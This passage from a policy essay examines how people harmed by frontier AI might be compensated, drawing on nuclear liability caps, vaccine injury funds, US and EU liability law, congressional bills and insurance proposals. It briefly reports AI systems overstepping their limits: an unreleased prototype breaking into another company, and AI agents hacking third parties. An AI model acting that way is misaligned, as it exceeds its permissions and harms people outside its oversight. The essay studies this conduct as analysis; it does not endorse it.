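Critics argue that the cap gives nuclear companies free insurance at their neighbours' expense. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that causes $116.3 billion of damage. The operators would pay $16.3 billion, leaving $100 billion uncovered. That uncovered damage averages $1 million a year, and the operator pays nothing for it. Unless Congress steps in, the people exposed to the risk bear that cost. The operator also has less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

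Estimates of the real subsidy vary by a factor of 36, largely because nobody knows how likely the largest accidents are. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at $21.7 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008.

Defenders of the cap reply that, in return, neighbours can claim compensation without proving fault and draw on an industry pool much larger than most single companies could pay. Without a cap, neighbours could sue for all their losses but would collect only until the operator went bankrupt. The US Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978 on similar grounds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap also helped encourage private investment in nuclear power.

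This argument supports the insurance and the pool more than it supports the cap. Japan and Germany require operators to carry insurance but leave their liability unlimited, so victims can also claim against the operator's other assets. A cap makes a difference only when the companies could have paid more, and in that case it protects their shareholders. If investors won't build reactors without that protection, the public may have good reason to provide it, but then taxpayers should guarantee compensation for the neighbours' losses above the cap.

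### No-fault payments for vaccine injuries

Someone who develops cancer years after a nuclear accident may be unable to prove that radiation caused it. People claiming compensation for vaccine injuries have the same difficulty, and the American scheme partly solves it by presuming that the vaccine caused the injury.

Congress created the scheme in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business. Its main features are a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents, and a table of recognised injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the scheme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. People with other injuries have to prove that the vaccine caused them, but nobody has to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. The payment for a death is $250,000. People normally have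 to apply to the scheme before suing the manufacturer.

Under a vaccine injury fund, everyone who buys the vaccine pays a little towards the few people it injures. This is fair partly because a vaccinated child also protects other children. A levy on AI use could support a similar fund for common and recognisable harms, perhaps including losses from certain kinds of AI-assisted fraud. Illness from a virus made with a model's help would be harder to cover, because the fund has to list the injuries it covers in advance, and doctors could not tell from a patient's symptoms whether a model had been involved.

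### What AI developers promise to strangers

The frontier safety frameworks deal with preventing harm, and none of the main ones is known to promise payment to third parties if prevention fails. OpenAI says it would respond to a safety incident by triaging the report, finding the cause, containing the damage, notifying the authorities where the law requires it and fixing the underlying problem, but it does not list compensating victims among these steps.

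The plans for dangerous models in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover security, monitoring and outside review, but include no fund for people those measures fail to protect.

Developers do make promises of this kind to paying customers. Since 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have offered to cover some business customers' costs if a copyright owner sues them over a model's output. Customers can ask for such terms before they buy, but the future victims of a cyberattack have no bargaining power and must rely on the law.

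### What a stranger must prove in the United States

Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The patient never used the model. To win a negligence case against the developer, the family would generally have to prove each of the following:

- **Duty.** The developer owed a duty of care to people like the patient. American courts are often reluctant to make one party answer for crimes committed by another, although they are more willing if the crime was foreseeable.
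- **Breach.** The developer did not take reasonable care. Many courts compare the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would have prevented, as Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. That resembles ALARP with a disproportion factor of 1, except that the victim has the burden of proof.
- **Causation.** The patient would have lived if the developer had taken care, and the carelessness was closely enough connected to the death. The developer could reply that the criminals would have used a rival's model, which turns marginal risk into a courtroom defence. It could also argue that the criminals' own decision broke the chain.
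- **Damage.** The patient's death would count. A nearby business that only lost sales because of the attack would usually recover nothing.

There are few precedents for compensating people exposed to risk from frontier AI. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility. This uncertainty matters because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other allies of the president argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. In October the administration's AI task force told companies to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents, but did not specify the consequences of refusing.

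Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more confident that old principles can adapt. He told senators that state law on civil wrongs could already hold AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. The patient's family would then not have to prove carelessness, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. They would still have to answer the argument about the rival's model.

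California's SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, according to the California State Senate, so it does not directly help a family seeking compensation. It may help indirectly, because if a developer broke its own published safety framework, the family's lawyers could use that as evidence.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes several changes that matter for AI:

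- Software, including AI, counts as a product. Its maker is liable for harm from a defect even if it took care.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely.
- Victims can claim for the loss of personal data and for medically recognised psychological harm, as well as for death, injury and damage to property.
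- Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability for a series of identical defects. The old rules allowed a cap of 70 million euros or more.

The directive also prevents a producer from paying a victim less because someone else contributed to the harm. In the hospital example, the developer would owe the family no less because criminals carried out the attack. But the family would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and people may disagree about how much resistance to criminals they can expect from a model. In most countries, a developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be important for systems whose behaviour surprises their makers.

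Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for products on the market or in use. In July, an unreleased OpenAI prototype broke into the company Hugging Face. The victim was a business and the model was not on sale, so a similar case in Europe would probably fall outside the directive on both counts.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of these cases. A victim who showed that a company had broken a relevant duty could sometimes have asked the court to presume that this led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims whose cases fall outside the product rules therefore depend on the separate fault laws of 27 countries. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents involving AI agents,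 some of them during testing, have since renewed calls for a European law. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, is among those calling for a new attempt.

### Liability bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed at least five approaches, none of which is law.

| Proposal | What would change |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | AI systems would count as products, and people harmed by a defective design could sue |
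| RISE Act, 2025 | Developers that disclosed enough about their models would be protected from some lawsuits |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026 | Developers and operators of AI agents would face civil and criminal liability for hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft, October 2026 | Third parties could sue developers more easily |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties |

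The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to Reason's critical article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). In most design cases, the victim would also have to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design that avoided or reduced the harm, according to the text on Congress.wiki. British inspectors ask operators a similar question, what more they could do, but the operator has to answer it, whereas the bill would leave that to a victim who did not build the model.

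The RISE Act, by contrast, could protect AI developers from liability when professionals use their models, if the developers have disclosed how the models work. A doctor who relied on a faulty AI treatment plan would remain liable to the patient. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team advised on the bill, objected that a company could accept liability and keep its methods secret.

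The autumn's proposals respond to hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. Hawley wants developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is meant to help people harmed by such agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

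The SAFE AI Act has the most ambitious rule for third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against them. The rule fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it fits the hospital attack less well because the model did what its user intended. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The bill's sponsors emphasised civil penalties for violations when they released an outline in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Penalties may deter a company, but they normally go to the government rather than the victims.

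### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Even a perfect liability law can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion. Each year its models have a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs strangers $10 billion, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs them $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million from the accident plus $1 billion from the catastrophe, or $1.1 billion a year.

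The developer could pay for the accident in full, but it could pay only $50 billion after the catastrophe. This limit reduces its expected payment for the catastrophe to $50 million. It therefore expects to pay $150 million a year for risks that cost other people $1.1 billion.

| Rule | Paid after the accident | Paid after the catastrophe | Share of expected loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability up to the developer's assets | $10 billion | $50 billion | 14% |
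| The same, plus a $100 billion industry pool | $10 billion | $150 billion | 23% |
| Liability capped at $16.3 billion, as for reactors | $10 billion | $16.3 billion | 11% |

Suppose a safeguard would halve both chances at a cost of $200 million a year. It would save the public $550 million a year on average but the developer only $75 million in liability. A developer that considered only its own costs would refuse it. The economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the problem of the "judgment proof" company, which has little reason to prevent losses it could never pay for.

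The example probably overstates how much the developer could pay, because much of an AI company's value comes from the profits investors expect. A catastrophe could end those expectations the same day and wipe out most of the $50 billion.

### Punitive damages and insurance

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller accident that shows the developer was running a risk too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk. The punitive damages should total, on average, the expected loss that ordinary liability leaves out. Under his proposal, courts could award them without the finding of malice or recklessness that American law usually requires.

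In the example, ordinary liability fails to cover $950 billion of the harm from the catastrophe, or $950 million a year on average. If smaller accidents happen once in 100 years, the court would have to add $95 billion to each award, which is more than the developer owns. If they happen every two years, it would have to add only $1.9 billion. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that also cause frequent smaller accidents, with awards the developer can afford. It also requires a judge or jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, on which experts disagree enormously. A court might award the added money to the victims of the small accident, but a public fund would be a better recipient because everyone faced the larger risk.

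Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for risk before an accident happens. Insurers could also charge less to developers with better safeguards, if they could tell which safeguards work. Many insurers have been cautious so far. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

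Cristian Trout, who has studied nuclear insurance as a model for AI, has suggested making developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic accidents and requiring them to carry insurance. Trout proposes that the government insure losses that private insurers can't bear. It would survey experts to estimate each developer's risk and charge a fee based on that estimate. The fees would give developers a reason to reduce risk even if no accident happened.

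A pool like the one for American reactors would also give AI developers a reason to report a careless rival instead of using the rival's carelessness to justify their own risks. Every nuclear operator may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. But each of perhaps ten AI developers would have to contribute more than $1.6 billion to match the $16.3 billion available for a reactor accident, and even that total is small compared with $1 trillion. Equal contributions also wouldn't reward the safest developer.

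### Sharing the profits

Other proposals would share the gains from AI even if no harm occurs. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, under which a developer promises to give away part of any extremely large profits. In one illustrative schedule, the developer pays nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and higher rates above that.

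World output is about $110 trillion a year, so the payments would begin at a profit of $110 billion. A company with a profit of $200 billion would give away 1% of the $90 billion above that threshold. That is $900 million, or about 11 cents for each of the world's eight billion people. A company with a profit of $5 trillion would owe much more, but the people exposed to its early models would have waited a long time. No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause.

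A government could act sooner by taking shares in AI companies or taxing their profits, and paying a dividend to every resident. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from part of its oil revenue since 1982. A national dividend would reach residents who never use AI, but not people abroad who face the same risk. OpenAI's non-profit foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares in 2025 and could spend some of their value abroad. But the foundation chooses which causes it supports, and people exposed to risk from OpenAI's models have no right to a payment.

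### Losses that money cannot reach

A payment to a bereaved family replaces income and may acknowledge a wrong, but, as Endörfer points out, nobody can compensate the person who died.

Compensation also depends on finding out who caused the harm. If someone releases an engineered virus, investigators may never learn who made it. Even if they find the attacker, they may not be able to tell which model the attacker used or whether it made a difference. A fund that pays without proof of cause would avoid this problem, but the developers that contribute most to the danger might pay no more into it than the others.

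A global disaster could destroy the developer, its insurers and the government that guaranteed them, and extinction would leave nobody to make a claim. Any payment to people exposed to these risks therefore has to be made before the harm occurs.

### Whether AI's general benefits count as compensation

Compensation is given for a particular burden, so the general benefits of AI don't qualify, although developers could argue that better medicines and cheaper services compensate people in advance. These benefits may be very large, but they depend on income and internet access, which don't determine who is exposed to the risk. For example, a programmer in London might save ten hours a week with a model, while a farmer in Burkina Faso has never used one. If a model helps to start a pandemic, the farmer is in at least as much danger as the programmer and may have worse medical care.

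The benefits also do not rise with the risk. If a developer drops a safeguard to release a model sooner, the farmer is in more danger and usually gets nothing extra. If the developer had to pay people for the risk they bear, that decision would cost it money.

Someone could reply that a large enough benefit makes the farmer better off overall, whatever its purpose. If a cheap new malaria vaccine saves the farmer's child, it would be odd to dismiss that benefit because nobody intended it as compensation. The reply is good where the benefit reaches the person at risk and would not have arrived without the risk, and such a benefit can make the exposure part of a fair exchange in Hansson's sense. But the farmer in particular has to be better off, and total figures for lives saved or economic growth cannot show that.

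Global risks make payment simpler in one respect. A nuclear operator has to work out who lives close enough to be in danger, but almost everyone is exposed to an AI catastrophe, so paying everyone the same amount would roughly match the exposure. At the British value used earlier, a yearly risk of 1 in a million would require paying at least £2 a person, or £16 billion a year for the world's population. The largest technology companies could afford that, but they would have to state how much risk they were paying for.
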